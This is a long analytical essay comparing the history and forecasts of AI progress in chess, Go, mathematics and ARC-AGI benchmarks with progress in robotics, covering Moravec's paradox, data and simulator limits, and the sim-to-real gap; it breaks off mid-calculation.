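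Zeng and colleagues showed that better software around a model can help even more. Their system, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with two Claude models whose weights had not changed. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the team used a stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80% and kept the better score. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on them in the standard setup.

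In ARC-AGI-3, models now learn the rules of their environment for themselves and then plan with them, which Sutton had hardly seen any system do. They do this within a single game, without any change to their weights. GPT-6 Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. However, a simple grid game is much easier to describe this way than a kitchen, and its rules stay the same from one attempt to the next.

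The winning score on hidden ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles also rose, from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, in a competition that required programs to run offline on limited hardware. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published in March, had noted that language models scored above 90% in many subjects on a test of knowledge but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It presented this gap as proof that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. The gap closed within the year, though the two challenges may still be separate.

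Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 76% on the one for the ARC-AGI-3 games. It used an open model, which recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it played. Frieder attributes the scores to many separate design and training choices. Much of this engineering was specific to the tests, which is what Chollet warned about. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch for the puzzles, scored 36% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score on the hidden set. This network presumably can't do anything else, so a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 is no longer good evidence of general ability. The results of general-purpose models are better evidence.

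ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones.

### Where the tests and the public successes disagree

ARC Prize says the models that proved the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results drew on the same abilities that its ARC-AGI-3 games test, including planning, memory and exploration. The timing is consistent with this, since scores on the games rose from almost nothing to the human level in the same months as the year's largest mathematical advances. Both kinds of result suggest that these models can work out things they haven't been told.

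The Go experiments are harder to reconcile with the public record, which includes AlphaGo Master's unbroken run of wins against top professionals. Those professionals were trying to play good Go, which doesn't usually lead to the positions that KataGo misjudges. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner for years before the attackers exposed this weakness. A long series of wins is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do against someone who is looking for its mistakes.

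A model can make many attempts at a proof and needs only one to succeed, but to win a chess game it has to play a long run of sound moves. It can therefore be good enough to settle an open conjecture and still too unreliable to beat a decent club player, which is why the chess results seem to conflict with those in mathematics. A proof assistant can reject failed proofs, but that doesn't help a model that has to act correctly the first time.

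The experiments also tested different systems from the ones that made headlines. Most of the transfer studies used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests with altered AIME problems used models that their developers had replaced by the autumn. These models' failures may not apply to the newest models, though Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the strongest models of its time, still lost half its accuracy when familiar problems were presented in an unfamiliar form.

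## How long each domain took and what forecasters expected

The history of a domain can cover decades, while tests of a particular model go out of date within months. The history shows how fast machines improved and how accurate informed people's forecasts were.

### Dates and durations

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has tried to work out how long machines took to cross the human range, from beginner to best player. The table combines its dates with others.

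| Domain | First attempt | Strong amateur | Level of the best people | Beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | About 1977 | 1997 by match, 2006 by rating | Rating of 3558 by 2020 |
| Go | 1968 | About 2010 | 2016–2017 | AlphaGo Zero rated 5135, the best human 3800 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 2022 | 2024 (silver medal) | 2026 (perfect score) | The exam can't measure it |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years between the first beginner-level chess program and one rated above the best human players. It starts in 1957 with Alex Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game, which had a rating of about 800. It ends in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, above Kasparov's 2851. It doesn't end with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, because winning one match didn't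 prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player.

By these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year until they reached the level of the best humans and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so the rate of progress changed little after they passed that level. The early figures are shaky, however. The rating of 800 comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another graph, from an article in Dr. Dobb's, appears to put a machine above 1000 in about 1950, before any program could play a full game.

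The record for Go is even sparser. Early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, establishes only that they had passed beginner level by 1987. Grace infers that Go programs became superhuman in 2017, because AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie. If that version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, then AlphaGo Zero should win more than half of its own games against him. This assumes that a player who beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one. That is usually true, but the program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs is an exception.

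The mathematical olympiad looks much faster, at about four years from first attempt to perfect score. That count starts in 2022, when an OpenAI model proved a few olympiad problems in Lean. Starting with the Logic Theorist in 1956 would make it 70 years.

### Computing power against playing strength

Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of Go programs over a similar period, to see how much of the programs' improvement was associated with faster computers.

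| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in rating per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | About 100% (since 1990) |
| Gain in rating for ten times the computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in strength that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points to a program's rating, and a program that gains that much should score about 80% against its former self. Steady progress therefore requires computing power that keeps multiplying. In chess, computing power growth of 38% a year is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. That corresponds to 0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 points a year, about nine-tenths of the average yearly gain.

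This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were improving their algorithms during the same decades and a simple comparison of strength with computing power attributes some of those gains to the hardware. Estimates of the gain from running a given program on faster hardware are lower. Deep Blue's team expected about 200 points from a machine ten times as fast. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives 30 to 60 points per doubling, or 100 to 200 for a tenfold increase.

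In Go, computing power explains only half the variation in strength, so programs with similar hardware must have differed a good deal. One reason is Monte Carlo tree search, which made programs much stronger from 2006 without faster chips. The near match between 242 and 246 may also be a coincidence, because Thompson and colleagues had to convert Go ranks into ratings.

### Why three successes make a weak trend

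Chess, Go and mathematics are poor evidence that machines master each new domain faster than the last. People chose these three domains after machines had succeeded in them, and other domains don't fit the sequence.

Some domains took about as long as Go or somewhat less. English draughts took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts, and backgammon took about two decades. StarCraft took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. Other domains were much quicker. On ImageNet, a test of identifying what is in a photograph, AI Impacts (2020) found that machines took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Brundage found that programs for Atari games were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before surpassing it.

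In 2015 Grace thought that the clearest cases of machines quickly crossing the range of human ability were in easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic and simple board games. The mathematical olympiad is neither easy nor narrow, yet machines crossed the human range there quickly too, at least if one counts from 2022.

Driving, by contrast, has taken longer than early results suggested. In October 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95% of the time. Thirty years later, the leading driverless taxi company, Waymo, served five major American cities and still relied on people who could instruct its cars remotely. A forecaster who took the 1995 trip to mean that driving was 95% solved would have greatly underestimated how long the rest would take.

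Leaving out unfinished domains, such as household robotics, makes progress look faster than it was. Suppose machines mastered three skills after 20, 30 and 40 years, and people have worked on two others for 60 years without success. The three successes took an average of 30 years, but the average for all five will be at least 42.

How long AI takes to cross the range of human skill also depends on when somebody makes a serious attempt. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started its Go project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken the same algorithms straight from amateur to superhuman play. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which set out to time these crossings, found that developers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed the average person.

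Robotics has no single score like a chess rating, and no famous match marks its progress. The closest thing to a long-term record is an index in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which estimates that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't.

### Chess forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Accounts date the prediction to either 1957 or 1958. Simon (1998) explained in an email that they made it at a meeting in 1957 and published it the next year. They had some grounds for confidence. The passage reproduced by Conversable Economist mentions a program that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another that played a fair game of checkers, and a computer that composed music. But reaching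 the world championship took 40 years instead of ten.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He saw no need to play a formal match until 1977, when a program called Chess 4.5 began doing well. He won the deciding match, and the bet, in 1978. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

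Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who worked on a chess program, expected programs to reach master level by 1975. Leykekhman points out that they reached international master level only in the late 1980s.

Forecasts made close to the milestone were more accurate. *ComputerChess History*, written before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, says his defeat was inevitable but might still take "a few years".

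### Go forecasts

In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer", but it took 19 years.

Brundage knew of no careful poll to support the common claim that experts in 2016 thought success at Go was still a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed about ten years in a 2014 interview with *Wired*. But Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a simple form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In January 2015, Grace described Go programs as "getting close".

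The best long-range forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 simply extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs. He predicted that they would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early. The forecast's accuracy was partly luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have moved the date back if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015.

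Brundage also made a projection before the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind had measured how much stronger AlphaGo became with more processors at two seconds per move. Brundage extended that trend to about five minutes per move and got a rating of about 3500, which was Lee's level. He warned that the gains from hardware might shrink at higher levels, but the projection was about right. DeepMind had also improved the program.

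### Forecasts about mathematics

Simon and Newell also predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996, 29 years after that deadline, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The unit distance result of 2026, 59 years after the deadline, is a better candidate if the theorem has to be important to mathematicians outside a small specialty.

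By the 2020s, people were instead underestimating progress. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, were debating whether AI progress would be gradual. They chose the mathematics olympiad as a question on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano, after studying the problems and medal thresholds, gave 8%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

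Yudkowsky won, but the result is only weak evidence of which of them understood AI progress better. He had thought gold about twice as likely as Christiano did, so an observer should double the odds in his favor, for example from even to two to one. Both of them considered gold unlikely, which is at least as interesting.

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred new problems whose answers a program can check. The best models solved about 2%. Terence Tao expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least", and Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the models of the time. He was presumably thinking of the harder problems, since models had already solved a few. A month later OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25%.

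This was a weaker refutation than it seemed. About a quarter of the problems on the test were at the level of an advanced olympiad or undergraduate contest, and o3 might have solved mostly those. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 also scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Still, AI had settled the unit distance problem within 18 months of Tao's remark and the Navier–Stokes problem within 22 months, and both are surely harder than anything on the test.

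In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, 352 researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences estimated when machines would have an even chance of doing various tasks. The median estimate for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, was about 2050. In late 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

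The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who worked on AI professionally. Their median estimate for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, or about 2050, but it took three. Mathematicians did no better, and Leykekhman reports that mathematicians agree on almost nothing about AI except that nobody expected such advances even a year ago.

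Another weakness of the surveys is that much of the answer evidently depends on the wording of the question. In 2023 the respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. The questions differ, since an occupation may include tasks that people prefer to leave to humans, but that hardly accounts for a gap of 69 years.

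### Robot forecasts

Experts in the 1950s thought that within a decade or two robots would clean floors, mow lawns and end drudgery. Moravec, who spent his career on robot vision, recalled this failed prediction in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* in 2008. He expected robots as big as people to do simple chores, such as dusting and taking out the garbage, by 2010 and to have human intellectual abilities by 2040.

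His reasoning started with the retina, which processes about a million small regions of an image. It looks for edges and motion about ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from experience that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each such detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that the brain has 75,000 times the computing power of the retina's processing circuits because it weighs about 75,000 times as much. He rounded the result up to 100 trillion instructions per second. A home computer in 2008 could perform 10 billion per second. Closing that 10,000-fold gap takes about 13 doublings, or 20 to 27 years if computing power doubles every 18 months to two years.

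The failure of the first part of the forecast is more revealing. Moravec expected the chore-doing robots of 2010 to need about 20 billion instructions per second. By his own account, a few desktop computers already managed 50 billion in 2008, but the robots didn't appear. Either the chores require far more computing than he estimated, or the robots lacked something other than computing power.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) charts many past forecasts about robots for the home or for general use, showing when people made each forecast and what date they gave, under the title "Robotics is always about a decade away". In 1983 *Time* quoted a Wall Street analyst who thought personal robots would need another ten years to find their real market. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot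 by 2020.

How far off the 1983 analyst was depends on what counts as a personal robot. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks says a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. The forecast was only about nine years too early if those count, but it is already 33 years too early if a personal robot has to do many different jobs.

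Brooks has kept the most systematic record, publishing dated predictions about robotics, driverless cars and space travel on 1 January 2018 and scoring them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that they "held up pretty well" but that he was a little too optimistic. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared two robot predictions correct 18 months ahead of time. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none would be in service carrying parcels from a van into a house.

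Brooks's score is less impressive than it looks, because most of these predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction counts as correct whether the event happens that year or a century later, so it can show that other people were too hopeful without showing that Brooks knew when the event would happen.

One of Brooks's predictions was arguably too pessimistic. He said no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but Waymo offered one by 2025. Brooks doesn't count it, because people can intervene remotely. Yet he agreed to count services like Waymo's when he scored a different prediction, about services in 50 cities, because there were far too few of them to prove him wrong.

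The AI Impacts surveys covered both physical and intellectual tasks. In 2016 the median respondent expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, some 28 years before machines could match the best Putnam contestants. Machines reached the Putnam milestone first, and 2022 passed without such a laundry-folding robot. In 2023 the respondents expected robots to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before AI solved a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, but the mathematics will probably come first again.

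Bold forecasts continued in January 2026, when Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that humanoid robots would match human ability within the year. In October, *MIT Technology Review* still reported that the most advanced robots were very likely to fail at tasks outside their training data, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in service will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

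### Which way the errors ran

In this table, a forecast is too early if its date arrived before the event did, and too late if the event came first.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy and Michie, 1968: a program beats Levy | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Botvinnik: master-level chess | 1975 | Late 1980s | More than 10 years too early |
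| Hut, 1997: computers beat humans at Go | About 2097 | 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| Yamashita, 2011: superhuman Go | 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom, 2014: the same | About 2024 | 2016 | About 8 years too late |
| Bowling, 2015: the same | 2020 at the latest | 2016 | None |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 years too early |
| Survey, 2016: best Putnam entrants | About 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years too late |
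| Survey, 2023: major open problem | About 2050 | 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| Analyst, 1983: market for personal robots | 1993 | 2002 or not yet | 9 years or at least 33 years too early |
| South Korean minister, 2005: a robot in every home | 2020 | Not yet | At least 6 years too early |
| Moravec, 2008: robots that do simple chores | 2010 | Not yet | At least 16 years too early |
| Survey, 2016: laundry at shop speed | About 2022 | Not by then | Too early |
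| Brooks, 2018: unrestricted driverless taxis | 2032 or later | 2025, with remote help | At least 7 years too late, if Waymo counts |

Early forecasts about games and mathematics appear to have predicted milestones too soon and later ones too late, while forecasts about robots have nearly always been too soon. Someone who expects rapid progress in robotics could conclude that the field is still in the first phase and will soon start to beat forecasts, while a sceptic could conclude that robotics does not follow the same pattern.

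We can't use the table to decide between them, partly because most of the pattern, in which forecasts are first too early and then too late, would appear even if forecasters knew nothing. Suppose that every year from 1957 to 1996 someone had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in ten years. The first 30 forecasts would have been too early, the one made in 1987 exactly right, and the last nine too late.

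Robot forecasts look so bad for the same reason. Until an event happens, a forecast of its date can be shown to be too early but not too late. In 1996, all the forecasts of a computer chess champion whose dates had passed were also too early. One would therefore expect a long run of premature predictions whether household robots were five years away or fifty.

A habit of always predicting "ten years" can't explain the largest errors, because it could never produce a forecast 80 years too late, like Hut's, or 24 years too late, like that of the 2023 respondents. Experts expected machines to take longer than they did to succeed at Go and at research mathematics. But those are only two domains, and other people came close to the right date for Go.

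The sample is also small and badly chosen. Two of the rows come from Simon and Newell and three from the surveys, and people tend to remember and quote forecasts that were very wrong and forget sensible ones. The category "robots" also covers very different tasks. Rivière and Denain of Epoch AI find that companies already use robots commercially for navigation, such as food delivery, but not for most household and industrial tasks. The only robot forecast in the table that may have given too late a date was about driving, which is a navigation task.

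The methods behind the forecasts are a better guide than the direction of their errors. Yamashita extrapolated from the recorded strength of Go programs, and Brundage from a measured relation between hardware and strength. Moravec extrapolated from computer speed and had to guess what a given speed would let a robot do. His forecast of computing power for 2010 was fine. Nobody in 2008 had a rating of robots' skill at household chores to extrapolate from, and a robot that performs a task in a demonstration may still fail at it in an ordinary home.

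## Arguments from the sequence to robotics

People often reason about robotics from chess, Go and mathematics because nobody has a long record of robots' skill at household or factory work. Some conclude that physical skill will be the last thing machines master, and others that it will be next. A few think the earlier successes depended on conditions that robotics doesn't offer.

### Moravec's paradox

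In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to give computers an adult's skill at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. People now use the term *Moravec's paradox* for the idea that tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, are harder for machines than tasks people find hard, such as chess. Deep Blue chose its own moves against Kasparov, for example, but a member of IBM's team sat at the board and moved the pieces.

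Moravec thought evolution was the reason. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for a very long time, so people perceive and move extremely well without noticing it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

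Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, develops this explanation, starting from the size of the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds. Each letter carries two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes (Erdil says 400). The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing the strength of each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't specify the connections one by one. Erdil concludes that evolution shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that people learn the rest during their lives.

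He estimates that this learning takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computing and far more data, so he reasons that the brain must have better algorithms for the skills at which people still do better. Evolution should have produced its best algorithms for skills that are old and that strongly affected survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Formal reasoning is too new for this to have happened. Basic communication is old, but skill at it was of little use to an animal whose companions communicated poorly.

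Erdil also explains that people misjudge which tasks are difficult because they call a task hard when the best performers are much better than the typical person. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nearly everyone walks competently. He suggests, as a rough guide, that the further the best people are ahead of others with equal training, the sooner machines will probably take over the task.

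A reader objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than most people could ever become. Another replied that gymnastics is too recent for evolution to have shaped it, and that running is a fairer test. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old can walk the distance in about nine. That is 4.5 times as long, but giving the same person 4.5 times as long to think as a chess champion would not be enough to win. The reply is sensible, but the signal is still hard to use because running times and chess skill have no common scale.

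In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to take over much of mathematics, research and software engineering early, along with some art and parts of senior management. He expected it to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Mathematics and programming have changed first. This only modestly supports the theory, because language models were already improving quickly at both, and a forecaster could have extrapolated that trend without considering evolution.

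### How the choice of tasks can create a paradox

Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them. He divides tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Playing noughts and crosses; measuring how bright a picture is | Playing football |
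| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like noughts and crosses, which are easy for both people and machines, and nobody remarks on it. Tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices, get little attention because there is almost no progress to report. Suppose each of the four groups contained 100 tasks. Knowing that a task was hard for people would not then help a forecaster predict whether it was hard for machines. But if researchers ignored the tasks that were easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that was hard for people would be easy for machines, and the paradox would appear to hold without exception.

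This is a good reason not to use the paradox as a general rule, but over the past 70 years chess has still been easier to automate than handling objects.

Narayanan also objects that the paradox may give people false comfort about the future. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they didn't yet have the hardware. Something similar could happen in robotics. The roboticist Ken Goldberg may be an example of someone taking false comfort from the paradox. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he uses it to explain why robots struggle to pick up a glass, and says that the trades are "very safe".

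Erdil's version can explain the progress in machine vision. He expects machines to master a task sooner if they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and the internet supplied enormous numbers of photographs. On this view, evolution matters less, and the important question is whether robots can get comparable data.

### Football as the next test

Other researchers concluded from Deep Blue's victory that the next challenge should take place in the physical world. In 1997 a group led by Hiroaki Kitano and Manuela Veloso founded RoboCup, a football competition for robots. Its goal is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human world champions under official FIFA rules by 2050.

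At the time of the first robot football tournament, only a handful of laboratories could build a humanoid robot that walked. The tournament had only wheeled robots and simulated players, according to Robohub's *Why football, not chess, is the true final frontier* (2016). Early humanoid players almost always fell over when they kicked the ball. By 2016 many laboratories had teams of five or six humanoids. In a full match, a robot would have to time a kick while running, find the ball against a glaring sun, keep its footing on wet grass, carry enough energy for 45 minutes, and collide with people without injuring them.

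The organisers make the conditions harder every year. In 2015 they replaced the green carpet with artificial turf and made the ball and goalposts white, so the robots could look worse than the year before even if they had improved. The final goal has stayed the same, which makes it difficult to redefine success afterwards.

A fixed goal can still be the wrong one, as chess showed. Football requires perception, balance and cooperation, so it is much closer to ordinary physical work than chess is. But engineers could build robots for football alone, and those robots might be unable to do other physical tasks, such as making a bed.

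### Following the path of language models

Jim Fan, who leads a robotics research group at Nvidia, thinks robotics will develop the way language models did. He calls this "the great parallel". *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises the talk in which he argued this in April.

| Stage | Language models | Robots, according to Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Predict the next piece of text | Predict what will happen next in the physical world |
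| Fine-tuning | Learn to do useful work | Learn the actions that matter for a real robot |
| Reinforcement learning | Get better at reasoning than imitation allows | Become reliable at physical tasks |
| Automated research | AI speeds up AI research | Robots design and build better robots |

Many robots now run on a *robot model*, a network trained on robot data that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, which developers make by taking a model that can already interpret text and images and adding a part that outputs movements. Fan says such models have most of their parameters in the wrong place, which makes them good at "nouns" and weak at "verbs". His example is a robot that moved a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It had to recognise her, but the movement was simple.

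Fan would start from models that generate video. To predict the next frame of a falling cup, a model has to learn something about gravity, even if nobody programmed it in. Nvidia's Dream Zero predicts the next few seconds of video and the robot's movements together. Fan says the movement works when the predicted video is right and fails when it is wrong. He compares Dream Zero to GPT-2, an early language model, because Dream Zero gets the general shape of an unfamiliar movement right but isn't yet reliable.

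He also expects robot data to come from a new source. Developers usually collect it by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Fan says this yields about three hours of data per robot per day in practice. Nvidia instead trained Ego-Scale on 21,000 hours of first-person video recorded by people, then added 50 hours of motion-capture data and only four hours of teleoperation. The system could sort cards and handle syringes with a robot hand that can move in 22 independent ways.

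The model's prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled. A similar pattern helped persuade companies to spend heavily on larger language models. The result is encouraging, but prediction error doesn't measure the share of jobs a robot completes, and the error can fall while the robot still drops things.

The history of language models gives Fan's argument some support. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in an interview introduced by McDowell (2026) that he was surprised a model could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. If models could learn language without acting, robots may also need less experience of acting than roboticists expect.

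Other researchers doubt the parallel. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses why robots may need a fundamentally different kind of training. Vision-language-action models are also less obsolete than Fan suggested. Google DeepMind's newest robot model is still one, as *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced in November.

Fan's dates have less support than his method. He expects robots to pass a "physical Turing test" within two or three years, meaning that across a wide range of activities nobody could tell whether a person or a robot had done the work. He is also 95% certain that robotics will reach the end of its development by 2040. He argues that it took 14 years to get from AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified photographs, to AI that does research, so another 14 should be enough. The only reason he gives for expecting the two periods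 to be the same length is the general claim that technology advances exponentially.

Nvidia sells chips to robot developers and has made optimistic predictions before. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that robotics' "ChatGPT moment" was around the corner. A year later, Fortune noted that a company press release said the moment was "here", while Huang said in his speech that it was "nearly here".

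### Is intelligence the missing part?

Progress in AI might improve robots very quickly if their bodies are already adequate. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, came close to this view in September 2025. He said that an AI's understanding of the physical world was critical for robotics and "probably what's missing from it today", according to the transcript in Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). But he also worried about hardware, because a company that built factories for one design might find a better robot available six months later.

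By January, Hassabis gave hardware more weight. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) lists three obstacles he named: algorithms that need too much data, a shortage of that data, and hardware, especially hands. Studying robotics had given him "a newfound appreciation for the human hand". He still expected a breakthrough within 18 months to two years.

Teleoperation offers a rough way to separate the two explanations, because a person's intelligence controls the robot's body. Operators can fold towels this way, so existing robot hands are good enough for towels, and a robot that can't fold one by itself must lack something else. The test is less informative when the operator fails, because operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and a program might make better use of the robot's sensors.

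Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes problems of both kinds. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have up to 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have put thousands of sensors in a fingertip, but no robot hand combines human flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. The tiny sensors can't yet withstand heavy use. Newman also mentions picking out an object in a crowded scene, reaching a spice bottle at the back of a shelf, and replanning when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. A robot in a nursing home would have to distinguish a resident's normal uneven step from the beginning of a fall.

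He warns that videos of robots reveal little about these problems. A company may show the one success in 100 attempts, choose a setting that avoids the difficulties, or edit out the delays.

A long list of problems won't necessarily take long to solve. In 2019 a critic could have listed arithmetic, translation, programming and common sense as separate problems for language models, and developers then made progress on all of them with much the same method. Better training might likewise improve a robot's vision, planning and judgement together. But it can't make a fragile sensor last longer, so the problems with hands are a stronger reason for doubt than the length of the list.

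People inside the industry disagree too. The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* takes its title from Shao Tianlan, who runs the robotics company Mech-Mind. But Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics calls the manipulation of objects "almost a holy grail", and Daniela Rus of MIT says robots still need something like skin. Rus could supply a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but it might cost half a million dollars.

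### What chess, Go and mathematics had in common

Robotics may not belong in the same series as chess, Go and mathematics, because those three share several features that made them suitable for machines. The arguments so far assume that it does belong, as either an earlier or a later item.

| | Chess | Go | Mathematics | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a formal language | No |
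| Cheap simulator | Perfect | Perfect | A proof assistant computes the effect of each step | Good for walking, poor for most handling |
| Verifier | The rules | The rules | A proof assistant | Sometimes a sensor, often a person |
| Free retries | In training, but not in a match | In training, but not in a match | In training and on the real problem | Only in a simulator |
| Existing data | Hundreds of thousands of expert games | Tens of millions of positions from human games | Centuries of books and papers | About one year of recordings in the largest collection in 2025 |
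| Cost of an error | A lost game | A lost game | A discarded proof | A broken glass or an injured person |

The simulator matters most for training, since it made AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games possible. A robot can also practise in a simulator, but its performance usually drops when it moves to the real world. Roboticists call this drop the *sim-to-real gap*.

The size of the gap depends on the task, as Lee (2026) explains in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. The company Figure trained a robot to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which supplied years' worth of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without any adjustment. In a 2017 experiment, by contrast, a simulated hand that learned by trial and error to hammer a nail gripped the hammer awkwardly. According to a robotics executive whom Lee cites, walking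 is easier to simulate because "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a hammer shifts in the hand with every blow. A rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine is even harder to simulate.

A small calculation shows how a minor error in a simulator can ruin a movement. Suppose a robot lifts a glass that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) between two fingers. Each finger must press with a force of at least

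weight / (2 × friction)

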